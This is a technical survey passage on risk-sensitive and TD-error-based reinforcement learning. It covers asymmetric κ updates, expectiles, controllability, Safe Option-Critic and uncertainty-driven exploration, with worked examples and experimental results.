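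For the even gamble with κ = 0.5, this becomes 0.5 × ½(16 − v) = 1.5 × ½(v − 4), so v = 7. For the rare-loss gamble it becomes 0.5 × 0.9(12 − v) = 1.5 × 0.1(v + 8), and v is again 7. Other values of κ separate the gambles:

| κ | Even gamble | Rare-loss gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 8.8 | 9.14 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 5.2 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 4.06 | −7.13 |

A mildly cautious agent prefers the gamble with the rare loss. When κ is small, the resting value is roughly the mean minus κ times the average distance from the mean, and that distance is 6 for the even gamble but only 3.6 for the rare-loss gamble. Above κ = 0.5, the agent prefers the even gamble because the size of the rare loss outweighs its rarity.

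As κ approaches 1, the values approach the worst cases of 4 and −8 at different rates. At κ = 0.8, the even gamble's value has moved 80 per cent of the way from the mean to the worst case, while the rare-loss gamble's has moved only 44 per cent. Neuneier and Mihatsch found that, in general, a given κ makes the policy avoid risk more strongly when the worst transition is more probable.

They proved that the equation behind the rule has a single solution for every κ strictly between −1 and 1, and that Q-learning with a table of values converges to it. Learning slows as κ approaches 1. Each sweep through the states multiplies their bound on the remaining error by 1 − α(1 − |κ|)(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, halving that bound takes about 14 sweeps when κ = 0 and about 138 when κ = 0.9. A larger step size offsets some of this slowdown.

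### Expectiles

Statisticians call the resting value an expectile. The expectile of X at level ν is the number k that minimises a weighted squared error, with weight ν on outcomes above k and 1 − ν on outcomes below it. Level 0.5 gives the mean. In the κ rule the weights are 1 − κ and 1 + κ, so the agent learns the expectile at level (1 − κ)/2. For κ = 0.5 the level is 0.25, and for κ = 0.8 it is 0.1.

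Patel, Gupte and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement learning with an expectile-based objective* that expectiles are the only risk measures that are both coherent and elicitable. A measure of returns is coherent if it meets four conditions. First, a policy that never does worse than another gets at least as high a value. Second, adding a sure amount to every return adds that amount to the value. Third, doubling every return doubles the value. Fourth, splitting resources between two gambles gives a value at least as high as the weighted average of their separate values. Exponential utility fails the doubling condition. With β = −0.1, doubling the payments of the even gamble raises its value from 8.30 to 14.06 instead of 16.60. A mean-variance score can fail the first condition by rating a certain 10 above a gamble that pays 10 or 30.

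A risk measure is elicitable if its value minimises an expected error, so an agent can estimate it one sample at a time. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is coherent but not elicitable, so it has no equally simple update of its own.

Methods can use uneven weights for reasons other than caution. Patel and colleagues cite implicit Q-learning, a 2021 method for learning from a fixed set of recorded data. It uses an expectile level close to 1 to approximate the value of the best recorded action, but its objective is the ordinary expected return.

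### An attitude to surprises

The κ rule sets how strongly the agent reacts to bad surprises, but it does not measure how uncertain a state is. With κ = 0.5, a learned value of 7 could belong to the even gamble, the rare-loss gamble or a guaranteed payment of 7, and the agent keeps no record of which. An agent that also learned ordinary values could recover some of this information, because the gap between an ordinary value of 10 and a κ value of 7 shows that the outcome varies, but the κ rule does not include this step. Controllability, by contrast, tracks the size of the TD errors.

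While the agent is learning, the rule also weights errors caused by the agent's own wrong estimates in the same way as errors caused by random rewards. Suppose an action always gives a reward of 10, κ is 0.8 and the step size is 0.1. An estimate that starts at 20 closes 18 per cent of the remaining gap with each try, but one that starts at 0 closes only 2 per cent and is still at 6.4 after 50 tries. Both estimates eventually reach 10, but the agent remains too pessimistic for a long time about actions with fixed rewards that it initially undervalued.

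### The stock-market experiment

Neuneier and Mihatsch tested the rule on an artificial share whose price moved between 1 and 2. The price tended to rise, but the higher it was, the more likely it was to collapse. At each step the agent held either shares or cash. Cash earned nothing, and shares earned the relative change in price. Buying shares incurred fixed and variable transaction costs. The agent trained on 2,000 data points. Its trades did not affect the price, so it could learn from recorded prices without risking any money.

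With κ = 0.3, the agent was more cautious than a risk-neutral one only when it held cash and would have had to pay to enter the market. At κ = 0.8, it was also more cautious when it already held shares. At κ = 0.9, it chose shares in only five of the possible situations. The worst-case policy never invested, because the price could always fall.

They then picked a starting state from which a collapse was very likely and simulated 10,000 runs for each of three agents, with κ set to 0, 0.2 and 0.4. They compared the distributions of discounted returns by plotting their quantiles against each other. Higher κ reduced losses without significantly changing positive returns. A designer would want this result, since a variance penalty would have discouraged large gains as well. But the starting state favoured caution, so the comparison does not show how much profit a cautious agent would give up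 when starting from a low price that is likely to rise.

### Other ways to transform the error

The κ rule multiplies errors by one of two constants. Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, allow any increasing utility function u:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[u(δ) − x₀]

The estimate settles where the average of u(δ) equals the constant x₀. If u is a straight line, the result is ordinary Q-learning, and if it is two straight lines with different slopes, the result is the κ rule. An exponential curve gives exponential utility. For β = −0.1, that curve is u(δ) = (1 − e^{−0.1δ})/0.1, with x₀ = 0. At an estimate of 8.30, the even gamble produces errors of +7.70 and −4.30, which u converts to +5.37 and −5.37, so they average to zero. The convergence proof requires the slope of u to stay within fixed limits, so Shen and colleagues cut the exponential off at extreme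 values.

To model human behavior with the method, researchers had thirty volunteers play a stock-trading game with seven states. The volunteers invested 0 to 3 euros at a time over 80 rounds of three decisions each. The best path through the game required risky investments and had an expected return of 90 per round, while consistently cautious play lost 9.75 on average. Seventeen volunteers mostly followed the best path, six mostly followed the cautious one, and seven had no clear preference.

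Shen and colleagues scored models on how well they fit the data, with a penalty for extra parameters; lower scores were better. Applying a utility function to rewards lowered the score by 23 points compared with standard Q-learning, and applying it to TD errors lowered it by 500. In the fitted models, most volunteers were risk-averse about positive errors and risk-seeking about negative ones, which agrees with earlier findings in behavioural economics. These results are evidence that the rule describes human choices well, but they don't support using such a rule in a machine, since the six volunteers on the cautious path lost money by following it.

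Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, also aimed at exponential utility. They wrote that no model-free rule existed for it under general distributions, although Shen and colleagues had already described one, subject to the cut-off. Their own rule is

V(s) ← V(s) + 2α δ/(1 + e^{−βδ})

When β = 0, the rule is ordinary TD learning. When β is negative, the weight on large negative errors rises towards 2 and the weight on large positive errors falls towards 0. No update is more than twice the ordinary one, whereas an exponential transformation can produce very large updates. The rule is also easy to add to a deep network by rescaling the error.

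The rule gives up some accuracy. Delétang and colleagues proved that it settles at the exponential utility when the targets are normally distributed, but their experiment found a bias with uniformly distributed samples. With β = −0.1, the rule settles at about 8.10 for the even gamble and 8.29 for the rare-loss gamble, whereas their exponential utilities are 8.30 and 7.06. The agent would therefore choose the rare-loss gamble, even though the even gamble has the higher exponential utility.

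Delétang and colleagues tested deep agents in a grid world where the agent had 25 steps to reach a reward of 1. The agent lost 1 point for each step in water, and half the time a strong wind pushed it in a random direction. Across 1,000 runs for each of five values of β, agents spent a steadily larger share of their time in the water as β increased. The most cautious agent took the longest route around the water but did not always reach the goal, and the risk-neutral agent had the highest average return. In a separate choice between a fixed and a random payment, the cautious agents mostly accepted a lower payment in exchange for certainty. They also chose almost at random over a wide range of payments, and the researchers had no clear explanation for this.

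### Learning the whole distribution

In distributional reinforcement learning, the agent learns many statistics of the return for each state and action instead of a single value, so it doesn't have to commit to one risk measure during value estimation. These statistics are often quantiles, the values below which given fractions of the returns fall. To learn the quantile at level τ, the agent raises its estimate by ατ when the target is higher and lowers it by α(1 − τ) when the target is lower. The κ rule also weights the two directions differently, but its updates depend on the size of the error as well as its sign.

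Suppose the agent learns ten quantiles, at 5 per cent, 15 per cent and so on up to 95 per cent. For the even gamble, five settle near 4 and five near 16. For the rare-loss gamble, one settles near −8 and nine near 12. The agent can use these ten numbers to calculate the mean, the worst case or the CVaR for any multiple of 10 per cent. If the loss happened only once in 1,000 draws, though, all ten quantiles would settle at 12, so the agent's estimates would not include the loss.

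Patel and colleagues cite studies from 2019 and 2023 that use expectiles for the same purpose. In either version, someone still has to decide which number the agent should maximise and whether it applies to the whole run or to each step.

### One judgement per run or one per step

An agent can apply a downside measure once, to the total return, or at every step, to the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The rules that use κ, a general utility function, or Delétang and colleagues' sigmoid weight all apply it at every step.

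The results can differ greatly. Suppose an agent collects two undiscounted payments, each 8 or 2 with equal probability. The total is 16, 10 or 4, with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼. The CVaR of the total for the worst half is 7, the average of 4 and 10. If the agent applies the same CVaR at each step, it values each payment at 2 and the total at 4. With ten payments of 1.6 or 0.4, the CVaR of the total rises to about 8.5, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out. The step-by-step value is still 4, a total that occurs only once in 1,024 runs. (The worst case and undiscounted exponential utility are exceptions, as both give the same answer either way.)

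This makes a step-by-step agent's caution depend on when it learns what its rewards are. If it received the same uncertain total (16, 10 or 4) as a single reward, it would value that total at 7.

Applying the measure once can produce a plan that the agent later abandons. Suppose a coin toss gives a reward of 0 or 20, and after a 0 the agent chooses between a sure 8 and a gamble with an even chance of 4 or 16. The agent maximises CVaR for the worst half of all runs. That half returns 8 if the agent plans to take the sure 8 and averages 10 if it plans to gamble, so it plans to gamble. But if it applies the same measure to the remaining reward after receiving 0, the gamble is worth only 4 and it takes the sure 8. To keep to its plan, it would have to remember the earlier reward and its original criterion. A step-by-step agent chooses the sure 8 both in advance and when the time comes.

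This consistency is what makes TD learning possible. Köse and Ruszczyński (2020), in *Risk-Averse Learning by Temporal Difference Methods*, replace the expected value of the next state with a coherent risk measure σ. For rewards, their equation is

V(s) = r(s) + γσ(V(S_{t+1}))

σ depends on all the possible next states, so it can't be calculated from a single transition, and their method needs a separate unbiased estimate of it. They proved convergence for linear value functions when γ√(1 + d) is below 1, where d is the largest relative change that the risk measure can make to a transition probability. CVaR over the worst 10 per cent of outcomes can multiply the probability of a rare outcome by ten, so d is 9 and the proof requires γ to be below about 0.32. The method may still converge at higher values, but the proof does not cover the discount factors that most applications use.

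Expectiles can be applied at each step or to the total. According to Patel and colleagues, *Bootstrapping Expectiles in Reinforcement Learning* (Clavier, Rachelson and colleagues, 2024) builds the expectile into the equation for each step, and the resulting policy does not necessarily optimise the expectile of the total. Patel and colleagues optimise that directly. Their agent completes a batch of runs, estimates the expectile of the total costs and adjusts its policy to reduce it. At a level of 0.9 for costs, which corresponds to κ = 0.8, a run with a cost above the expectile has nine times the weight of a run with a cost the same distance below it. They proved that the average error of the estimated expectile shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of runs, and that no method can improve on this rate.

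They compared the method with three others on simulated robots: REINFORCE, which is a standard risk-neutral method, a variance penalty, and CVaR. The results are mean returns with standard deviations across test runs:

| Method | Reaching arm | One-legged hopper | Balancing pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | −28.5 ± 3.6 | 340 ± 130 | 997.9 ± 39.0 |
| Variance penalty | −20.8 ± 2.8 | 431 ± 137 | 998.3 ± 24.7 |
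| CVaR, level 0.9 | −28.1 ± 3.7 | 350 ± 167 | 965.0 ± 147.9 |
| Expectile, level 0.9 | −20.5 ± 2.8 | 1,055 ± 656 | 999.6 ± 11.3 |

The expectile agent had the highest mean return of the four on every task. Caution alone cannot explain this, because an agent that fully maximised the mean would do at least as well on that measure as any cautious agent. REINFORCE, which aims to maximise the mean, must therefore have stopped short of its optimum. Patel and colleagues suggest that the uneven weights may have helped training, but say they have no theoretical explanation. On the balancing pole, the expectile agent's returns also varied least, as a designer would hope of a cautious agent. On the hopper, they varied about five times as much as REINFORCE's, but Patel and colleagues consider that comparison meaningless because REINFORCE never learned to hop reasonably well.

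## Risk as large temporal-difference errors

A cautious agent can avoid states where it is often surprised, instead of weighting bad surprises more heavily than good ones. In *Smart Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Absolute Temporal Difference Errors* (Gehring and Precup, 2013), the agent keeps a running average of the absolute size of its TD errors for each state and action, and prefers actions for which that average is small. Gehring and Precup call these actions controllable because the agent can predict their effects.

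### Controllability

Controllability is minus the expected absolute TD error under a fixed policy π:

C^π(s, a) = −E[|δ_t| | S_t = s, A_t = a]

The highest possible controllability is 0. In the earlier example of a state that leads to another worth either 5 or 15, every error is still −4.5 or +4.5 after the agent has learned the correct value of 11, so the controllability is −4.5.

The agent learns controllability from the TD error it has already computed for its value update:

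C(S_t, A_t) ← C(S_t, A_t) − α′(|δ_t| + C(S_t, A_t))

The step size α′ is smaller than α, the step size for the values, so that the values settle first and the errors are less noisy. In the grid experiment, α′ was a tenth of α. If α′ is 0.01 and C starts at 0, one error of 4.5 moves C to −0.045, and 100 such errors move it to −2.85. An agent that uses features needs only one more set of weights, so the extra memory and computation grow linearly with the number of features.

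To choose an action, the agent maximises

Q(s, a) + wC(s, a)

where w is the controllability weight (Gehring and Precup write ω). C never enters the update of Q, so Q remains an estimate of ordinary return and the designer can change w without relearning what the rewards are worth. But the policy that Q describes depends on the learning algorithm. Gehring and Precup used Sarsa in their grid and helicopter experiments, and Sarsa learns the value of the policy the agent is following, including its caution. Q-learning would estimate the value of the best policy instead.

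Gehring and Precup chose the absolute TD error instead of its square because TD errors are very noisy. The errors depend on value estimates that keep changing, and a few extreme errors can dominate an estimated variance. The mean absolute error is less sensitive to outliers. It also has the same units as the return, so rescaling the rewards does not change which action the agent prefers.

For safety, however, the outliers may matter most. The even gamble on 16 or 4 and the rare-loss gamble on 12 or −8 both have a mean of 10 and a variance of 36. Their controllabilities are −6 and −3.6, so the agent rates the rare-loss gamble as safer. With w = 0.5, the rare-loss gamble scores 8.2 and the even gamble 7. The agent would even choose the rare-loss gamble over a guaranteed payment of 8. A squared error would at least have rated the two gambles equally.

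Unlike chaotic variance, controllability detects a gamble whose reward arrives a step later, because the TD error includes the value of the next state. But harm that the agent can predict doesn't affect controllability. Once the agent has learned that an action always leads off a cliff, the action's TD error is zero, and only its low Q-value deters the agent.

### The grid, the two paths and the helicopter

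Gehring and Precup first tested the method on an 18-by-18 grid with a fixed goal and several slippery patches. Each step from a normal square gave a reward of −1. Each step from a slippery square gave a random reward drawn uniformly between −12 and 10, so its mean was also −1. Trying to leave the grid brought a penalty of 10. The agent started at a random square and had up to 150 steps to reach the goal. Gehring and Precup ran 10,000 trials of 2,400 episodes each.

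The agent's map of controllability correctly marked the slippery patches. The agent learned faster than plain Sarsa, and its returns varied less across trials. Intermediate values of w gave the most stable value estimates at every step size tested. Because the mean rewards were equal, the agent lost no reward on average by avoiding a patch unless it had to take a longer route.

The setup also shows a weakness of measuring errors one step at a time. The reward is random only when the agent leaves a slippery square. Entering one gives a reward of exactly −1, so the error on entry is small once the values have settled. Once the agent is inside, every move out has a similarly noisy reward. The agent can detect the danger from outside only because the random rewards keep shifting the estimated values of the slippery squares. With a step size of α = 0.1, these estimates have a standard deviation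 of roughly 1.5, compared with 6.4 for the reward. A smaller step size would make the estimates more accurate but would also make the danger harder to detect from outside.

The second experiment extended controllability to later steps by adding the discounted controllability of the next state and action. The agent could take either of two otherwise identical paths to a goal, with a penalty of 1 per step. Several states on the paths looked the same to the agent, but one path contained a state that it could recognise. The agent that used controllability learned to prefer that path sooner than the agent that didn't. Giving controllability a moderate weight of 0.5 helped, but a very large weight slowed learning because the agent explored too little.

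The second environment was deterministic, but TD errors persisted because the agent gave a single value to states at different distances from the goal. More data would not have changed that. Exploration can also make TD errors persist. In both experiments, the agent took an action other than its highest-rated one 10% of the time. Since Sarsa's TD error uses the value of whichever action comes next, some error remained even where each action had a fixed result.

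The hardest test was a simulated helicopter that had to hover over a point in random wind. Twelve variables described its position, velocity, orientation and rotation. The agent had four controls with four settings each, which gave 256 actions. It lost reward in proportion to its distance from the hover point, plus a further penalty for crashing or drifting away, which was larger the earlier this happened. Gehring and Precup ran each version 50 times. They tuned the learning rate for the agent without controllability (w = 0) and used the same rate for the others, which if anything favoured the agent it was tuned for.

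Both agents with a positive weight flew significantly longer than the agent without one. The agent with w = 50 improved greatly early in training, but it explored too little and ended with a policy worse than the best one. A weight of 50 is extreme, since the agent will give up 50 units of expected return to reduce its average absolute error by 1.

Gehring and Precup explain why caution helped here, even though most theory supports optimism about the unknown. One bad action can crash a helicopter, which needs many good ones to stay in the air, and an agent that crashes early has less time to learn. The agent can also postpone a doubtful action without losing the chance to try it, because many sequences of actions lead back to the same situation. It could not safely postpone an action in a task that offered only one chance to try it.

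The theory covers less than the experiments do. Gehring and Precup state that the estimates of value and controllability converge together for a fixed policy, even with function approximation, but omit the details. If the policy changes during learning, a guarantee would require it to change slowly and smoothly. For the agent to reach the optimal policy, the influence of controllability would also have to fade. They considered this impractical and kept w fixed.

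### Penalising errors within options

*Safe Option-Critic* (Jain, Khetarpal and Precup, 2018) extended controllability to options. An option is a temporary policy, such as "go to the door", with its own rule for when to stop. In the option-critic architecture, which Pierre-Luc Bacon and colleagues introduced in 2017, the agent learns several options from experience and when to switch between them. Jain and colleagues have the agent maximise the expected return from its starting state and option, minus a weight times the expected squared TD error there.

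Squared TD errors have a direct mathematical link to return variance, but like variance, they have the drawback of being in squared units of reward. Unlike Gehring and Precup's method, this one applies the penalty during training, which changes the learned policy, so the designer cannot remove its effect afterwards by setting the weight to zero.

The first test was a grid of four rooms connected by hallways. The agent started at a random square and received a reward of 50 for reaching the goal. One action in five was random. Ordinary squares gave a fixed reward of 0. One hallway contained frozen squares, where the reward was random but also averaged 0. In the 2018 version, the frozen rewards were drawn uniformly from −15 to 15. The journal version, *Safe option-critic* (Jain, Khetarpal and Precup, 2021), used normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 15, which tripled their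 variance.

In both versions, the agent with the penalty had less variable returns. It mostly used the hallway without frozen squares, while the ordinary agent used both hallways about equally. Part of the difference may come from tuning, because Jain and colleagues tuned each agent's step sizes separately. The agent with the penalty updated its values with a step size of 0.5, compared with 0.1 for the ordinary agent. The journal version partly addresses this by varying only the weight, and a weight of 0.1 still gave the best combination of high and stable returns.

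They then trained deep agents for 80 million frames on three Atari games and tested them over 100 games. The table gives mean scores, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Weight on squared error | MsPacman | Amidar | Qbert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,285 (757) | 761 (204) | 16,881 (6,107) |
| 0.05 | 2,481 (909) | 569 (159) | 17,642 (3,347) |
| 0.10 | 2,711 (599) | 925 (212) | 14,490 (5,962) |
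| 0.15 | 2,056 (468) | 781 (169) | 1,478 (962) |
| 0.25 | 2,290 (855) | 459 (108) | 298 (134) |

The best weight for each game raised the mean score by 19 per cent in MsPacman, 22 per cent in Amidar and 5 per cent in Qbert, where it also nearly halved the standard deviation. But no single weight was best in all three games, and the best weight for Qbert gave worse results in Amidar than no penalty. In Qbert, raising the weight from 0.10 to 0.15 cut the score by about 90 per cent. Jain and colleagues attribute the poor results at high weights to agents avoiding risk so strongly that they stop exploring.

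These gains are also probably somewhat overstated, because Jain and colleagues chose the best of four weights using the same scores they report. The journal version describes the scores as averages over five training runs, although they are identical to the 2018 scores. The training curves in the journal version show only a marginal improvement in MsPacman and none in Qbert.

Jain and colleagues also watched recordings of the games. In MsPacman, the cautious agent ate the power pellets that make the ghosts flee, and it survived longer than the ordinary agent. They interpret this as the agent recognising where its rewards vary. A simpler explanation is that survival makes future rewards more predictable, and we can't tell from the recordings alone which explanation is right.

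The penalty covers only the starting state and option, which Jain and colleagues list as a limitation. In the four rooms, the agent could start almost anywhere, so training covered the whole grid. Atari games start from much the same screen each time, so the penalty, as the formula is written, directly affects only the first choice. It can affect later play only through the network's shared weights.

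### Which TD error the formula penalises

The formula in the 2018 paper does not match the algorithm that Jain and colleagues tested. Leaving out the notation for options, the paper defines the error as

δ = r(s, a) + γE[U(S_{t+1})] − Q(s, a)

where r(s, a) is the expected reward and U is the value of the next state. But the paper also defines Q(s, a) as r(s, a) + γE[U(S_{t+1})]. With exact values, the error is therefore zero for every state and action, however random the environment is. Taken literally, the formula penalises only the agent's mistakes about values, which is the opposite of the stated aim of avoiding places with random outcomes.

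The algorithm instead uses the reward and next state that the agent observed. In the example with next states worth 5 and 15, the formula gives an error of 0, while the algorithm gives an error of −4.5 or +4.5, which is 20.25 when squared either way. The experiments therefore test a penalty on noise, although the formula does not contain one.

The journal version replaces the expected reward with the observed reward R_{t+1} but still averages over next states. With exact values, the error becomes R_{t+1} − r(s, a), the same one-step difference that Vadori and colleagues sum to obtain chaotic variance. The frozen squares now have an expected squared error of 225, as intended. The state that leads to 5 or 15 still has an error of zero, because its reward is always 2. The algorithm again samples both the reward and the next state, so it also penalises random transitions that the new formula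 ignores.

The mismatch also affects the update rule. In both papers, Jain and colleagues derive the rule from an averaged error, and the journal version shows explicitly that this error does not change when the policy changes. A sampled error does change, because a different policy can narrow or widen the gap between the values of the possible next states. Suppose the agent could learn a careful manoeuvre that raises the worse state's value from 5 to 13. The errors would then shrink from 4.5 to 0.9, but the penalty in the update would not reward the agent for this. The penalty only makes starting actions with large errors less likely.

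### Two causes, one number

The main objection to both methods is that a large TD error can come from either random outcomes or an inaccurate value estimate. An action whose outcome is certain, but whose value the agent underestimates by 4.5, has the same controllability as one whose outcome varies by 4.5 in either direction. The agent should usually try the first action again, because a few more attempts will correct its estimate, whereas more attempts at the second won't improve the estimate.

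Gehring and Precup acknowledge that controllability reflects both the inaccuracy of the agent's values and the environment's randomness. It rises as the values improve, until only the randomness lowers it, and they consider the resulting caution useful in the helicopter task. The danger is that the agent stops trying an action because its estimate is poor, and the estimate then stays poor. This would usually happen after a few attempts, because an action that the agent has never tried looks perfectly controllable if all controllability estimates start at zero.

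Exploration researchers use the same signal with the opposite sign. In *Reward Prediction Error as an Exploration Objective in Deep RL*, Simmons-Edler, Eisner and colleagues (2019) train two value functions at the same time. The first learns the task in the usual way. The second receives the first one's absolute TD error as its reward, so it learns to reach situations the first predicts badly. Each function also learns from the other's experience, and after training the agent uses only the first to choose actions.

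Simmons-Edler and colleagues tested this method, called QXplore, on a simulated running robot that receives no reward until it has moved five units forward, which takes several hundred time steps. QXplore reached a mean reward of 200 after 4,000 episodes, while the fastest of three earlier methods needed 8,440. But those methods used a different learning algorithm, and when the researchers ran a bonus for unfamiliar states in their own code, it did about as well as QXplore on this task. QXplore was clearly better on three tasks in which a robot arm had to move an object to a changing target. An arm trained with the bonus for unfamiliar states found reward on only the easiest of the three.

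Late in training, QXplore's exploring policy made the robot run up to the reward threshold and stop short, or jump back and forth across it. The main value function predicted steady progress, so sudden stops produced large errors. In a simulator, this behavior can give the agent useful data about the threshold, but a policy that seeks the actions most likely to cause large prediction errors could be dangerous on a physical robot. Simmons-Edler and colleagues call their exploration "risky", in contrast to the "safe" exploration of Gehring and Precup, and advise against using it without further constraints where failures have real consequences.

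Griesbach and D'Eramo (2025), in *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization*, return to this idea and try to make it more stable. Their method, Stable Error-seeking Exploration, changes three things:

- At each step the agent chooses between the action of the main policy and that of the exploring policy, and favours whichever has the larger advantage by its own measure. The data then stay closer to what the main policy would do.
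- The exploring policy looks for the single largest discounted error ahead, where QXplore adds up all future errors. With a sum and γ = 0.99, endless wandering with errors of 0.2 per step is worth 20, so an agent would prefer it to reaching a goal with an error of 5 that ends the run.
- The exploring value function receives a summary of the main one, consisting of its outputs for 16 learned pairs of states and actions. It can then take into account that the errors change as the main function learns.

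Griesbach and D'Eramo tested the method on eight tasks, each with three kinds of reward, using 20 training runs per combination. They added it to Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm for continuous control, without retuning. With frequent, informative rewards, the two versions performed about equally. The new version did somewhat better when only reaching the goal earned a reward, and much better when every action was also penalized. In the pendulum task with action penalties, the original algorithm did not reach the goal in any run. The method brought no improvement on a one-legged hopping robot, even with difficult rewards. It also roughly doubles the computation.

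It also does not solve the problem of noise. Griesbach and D'Eramo point out that the TD error from a random reward never disappears, so the exploring policy may get stuck on it. Random transitions between states with different values have the same effect. An agent that maximises absolute errors would keep returning to the state that leads to 5 or 15 long after it had learned the correct value of 11, while Gehring and Precup's agent would avoid it.

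### Separating noise from ignorance

One way to isolate ignorance is to compare several value functions on the same transition. *Temporal Difference Uncertainties as a Signal for Exploration* (2020) trains an ensemble, a set of networks that start from different random weights and learn from different samples of the data. For each transition, it computes one TD error per network and uses the standard deviation of these errors as the exploration bonus. Because the errors are all based on the same reward and next state, luck in that transition affects them equally.

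Suppose two value functions estimate the example state at 8 and 14, but both estimate the next states at 5 and 15. If the agent arrives in the worse state, the temporal-difference errors are −1.5 and −7.5. If it arrives in the better one, they are 7.5 and 1.5. The errors differ by 6 in both cases because the estimates of the current state differ by 6. Once both estimates reach 11, the two errors are equal on every visit and the bonus is zero, although each error still has a size of 4.5. In practice, random samples keep the estimates slightly different, so the bonus may not reach exactly zero.

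Comparing TD errors also cancels part of any bias the networks share. If their average estimate is too high by b everywhere, their average TD error is off by only (γ − 1)b, which is 1 per cent of b in size when γ = 0.99.

The main test was Deep Sea, a grid of size N in which only one of 2^N policies finds the reward. In a harder version, each move goes wrong with probability 1/N and the agent cannot recover within the run. Of seven exploration methods, only the one based on the spread of TD errors did nearly as well as possible on both versions. Several others did well on the deterministic version but much worse on the random one. Replacing the spread of TD errors with the spread of the values lowered performance.

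On seven Atari games that are difficult to explore, the method's average score, measured relative to human players, was 30 per cent higher than the baselines'. It scored 5,233 in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 2,061 for the standard agent it was built on, but three earlier exploration methods had scored above 10,000.

An ensemble measures the agent's ignorance by how much its members disagree, so if they all make the same mistake, the spread is zero and the agent treats the value as known. To prevent this, the designer can add a different fixed random function to each network so that they disagree until data corrects them. These functions were essential on Deep Sea, where even a large bonus could not make up for their absence, but they made no significant difference in the Atari games.

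Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem of noise by giving the agent practice tasks with known answers. They generate a fixed random function f and construct a reward for which f is the correct value function:

r_f = f(S_t, A_t) − γf(S_{t+1}, A_{t+1})

A second network learns to predict f by TD learning from these rewards. The designer knows f, so the error is the distance between the prediction and the value of f. The exploration bonus is the largest such distance across several random functions.

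With these rewards, the environment is as random as before, but its randomness causes no TD error in a network that has learned f correctly. Suppose γ = 0.9, and f is 11 in the current state and either 5 or 15 in the next. The constructed reward is 6.5 if the next state's f is 5 and −2.5 if it is 15. The TD error is 6.5 + 4.5 − 11 = 0 in the first case and −2.5 + 13.5 − 11 = 0 in the second.

The agent chooses actions that maximise value plus a weighted bonus, the same form as Gehring and Precup's rule but with the opposite sign. The networks have usually not learned f for actions the agent has never tried, so those actions tend to have a high bonus from the start. The bonus can therefore encourage the agent to try them, unlike a bonus it receives only after visiting a state, which comes too late to encourage the first visit.

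Wahab and colleagues tested their agent in a Deep Sea grid with 1,275 reachable states and no reward. It visited every state within 10,000 episodes, while the four established methods they compared it with did not. It also learned fastest and reached the best final performance on four classic exploration tasks. Results on six Atari games, with three runs each, were less clear. The method beat Bootstrapped DQN, an ensemble method, in all six, but two methods based on reward bonuses matched or exceeded it in some. Wahab and colleagues found that the bonuses always shrank to zero in their experiments, though no theory guarantees this while the policy is changing.

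The constructed rewards are unrelated to the real task, so the bonus measures how well the agent knows the effects of its actions, including effects that don't affect its return. The spread of an ensemble's TD errors is more relevant to the task because it reflects disagreement about the actual return.

None of these exploration methods estimates noise, which a safety measure would need to do. *Generalized Gaussian Temporal Difference Error for Uncertainty-aware Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) estimates both quantities using several critics, which are networks that predict values. For noise, each critic also predicts the shape of the distribution of its TD errors. A shape of 2 gives the normal bell curve, and lower numbers give heavier tails, so extreme errors are more frequent. The scale is fixed at 1, so the shape also determines the variance, which is 0.5 at a shape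 of 2, 2 at a shape of 1 and 120 at a shape of ½. For each transition, critics that predict less variance get more weight.

Kim and colleagues measure ignorance by the variance of the critics' TD errors on the same transition, adjusted for heavy tails. One part of the training objective gives less weight to transitions on which the critics disagree. The 2020 method rewards the agent for finding nearly the same signal, but here the signal makes training more stable and does not directly affect which actions the agent explores.

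The separation is only approximate. Critics learn the shape from TD errors that include their own mistakes, so a high noise estimate early in training may instead reflect how little the critic has learned. Fixing the scale also prevents a critic from representing errors that are large but have normal tails. Kim and colleagues call both measures heuristics and do not treat them as calibrated estimates. In several settings, their method improved on versions that assume normally distributed errors, but the gains depended on the task.

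### Choosing the sign of the bonus

The methods differ in what they measure and in what remains once the agent has learned the correct values:

| Method | Signal | Effect on the agent | What remains in a random environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gehring and Precup | Average absolute TD error | Avoids it | Noise |
| Safe Option-Critic | Squared TD error at the start | Avoids it | Noise |
| QXplore | Sum of future absolute TD errors | Seeks it | Noise |
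| Stable Error-seeking Exploration | Largest absolute TD error ahead | Seeks it | Noise |
| Temporal Difference Uncertainties | Spread of TD errors across an ensemble | Seeks it | Little or nothing |
| Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors | Largest error on random value functions | Seeks it | Little or nothing |

An agent has no reason to seek noise in order to learn, and it should avoid noise whenever variable outcomes are harmful. How it should respond to ignorance depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In a simulator, where a crash wastes only computing time, the agent should explore what it does not know. An agent flying a physical helicopter should stay close to what it has already learned, at least until it can fly reliably. With separate estimates of noise and ignorance, an agent could penalise noise in both settings, but reward ignorance in the simulator and penalise it in the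 air. With a single TD error, the designer has to give noise and ignorance the same sign.

A designer who has only the single number can still change its weight over time, but the two groups that penalise it recommend opposite schedules. Gehring and Precup suggest lowering the weight during training when the application is not safety-critical, so the agent starts cautiously and later moves towards the best policy. Jain and colleagues suggest starting the weight near zero, so the agent explores freely, and raising it later to keep the agent out of unsafe states.

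Both schedules make sense, because TD errors mostly reflect ignorance early in training and mostly noise later. A falling weight suits tasks in which early accidents cut learning short and variable outcomes do little harm afterwards. A rising weight suits agents that train where accidents do little harm and then work where they do serious harm. If accidents do serious harm throughout, neither schedule is adequate, because each leaves the agent with little caution either early or late.

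## Risk as the probability of reaching an error state

Every measure so far depends on rewards, so none gives the probability of a particular accident. Geibel's *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk* (2001) defined risk as the probability of ever entering one of a set of "fatal" states. Geibel and Wysotzki's *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2005) called these states error states and tested the idea on a grid and on a simulated tank in a chemical plant.

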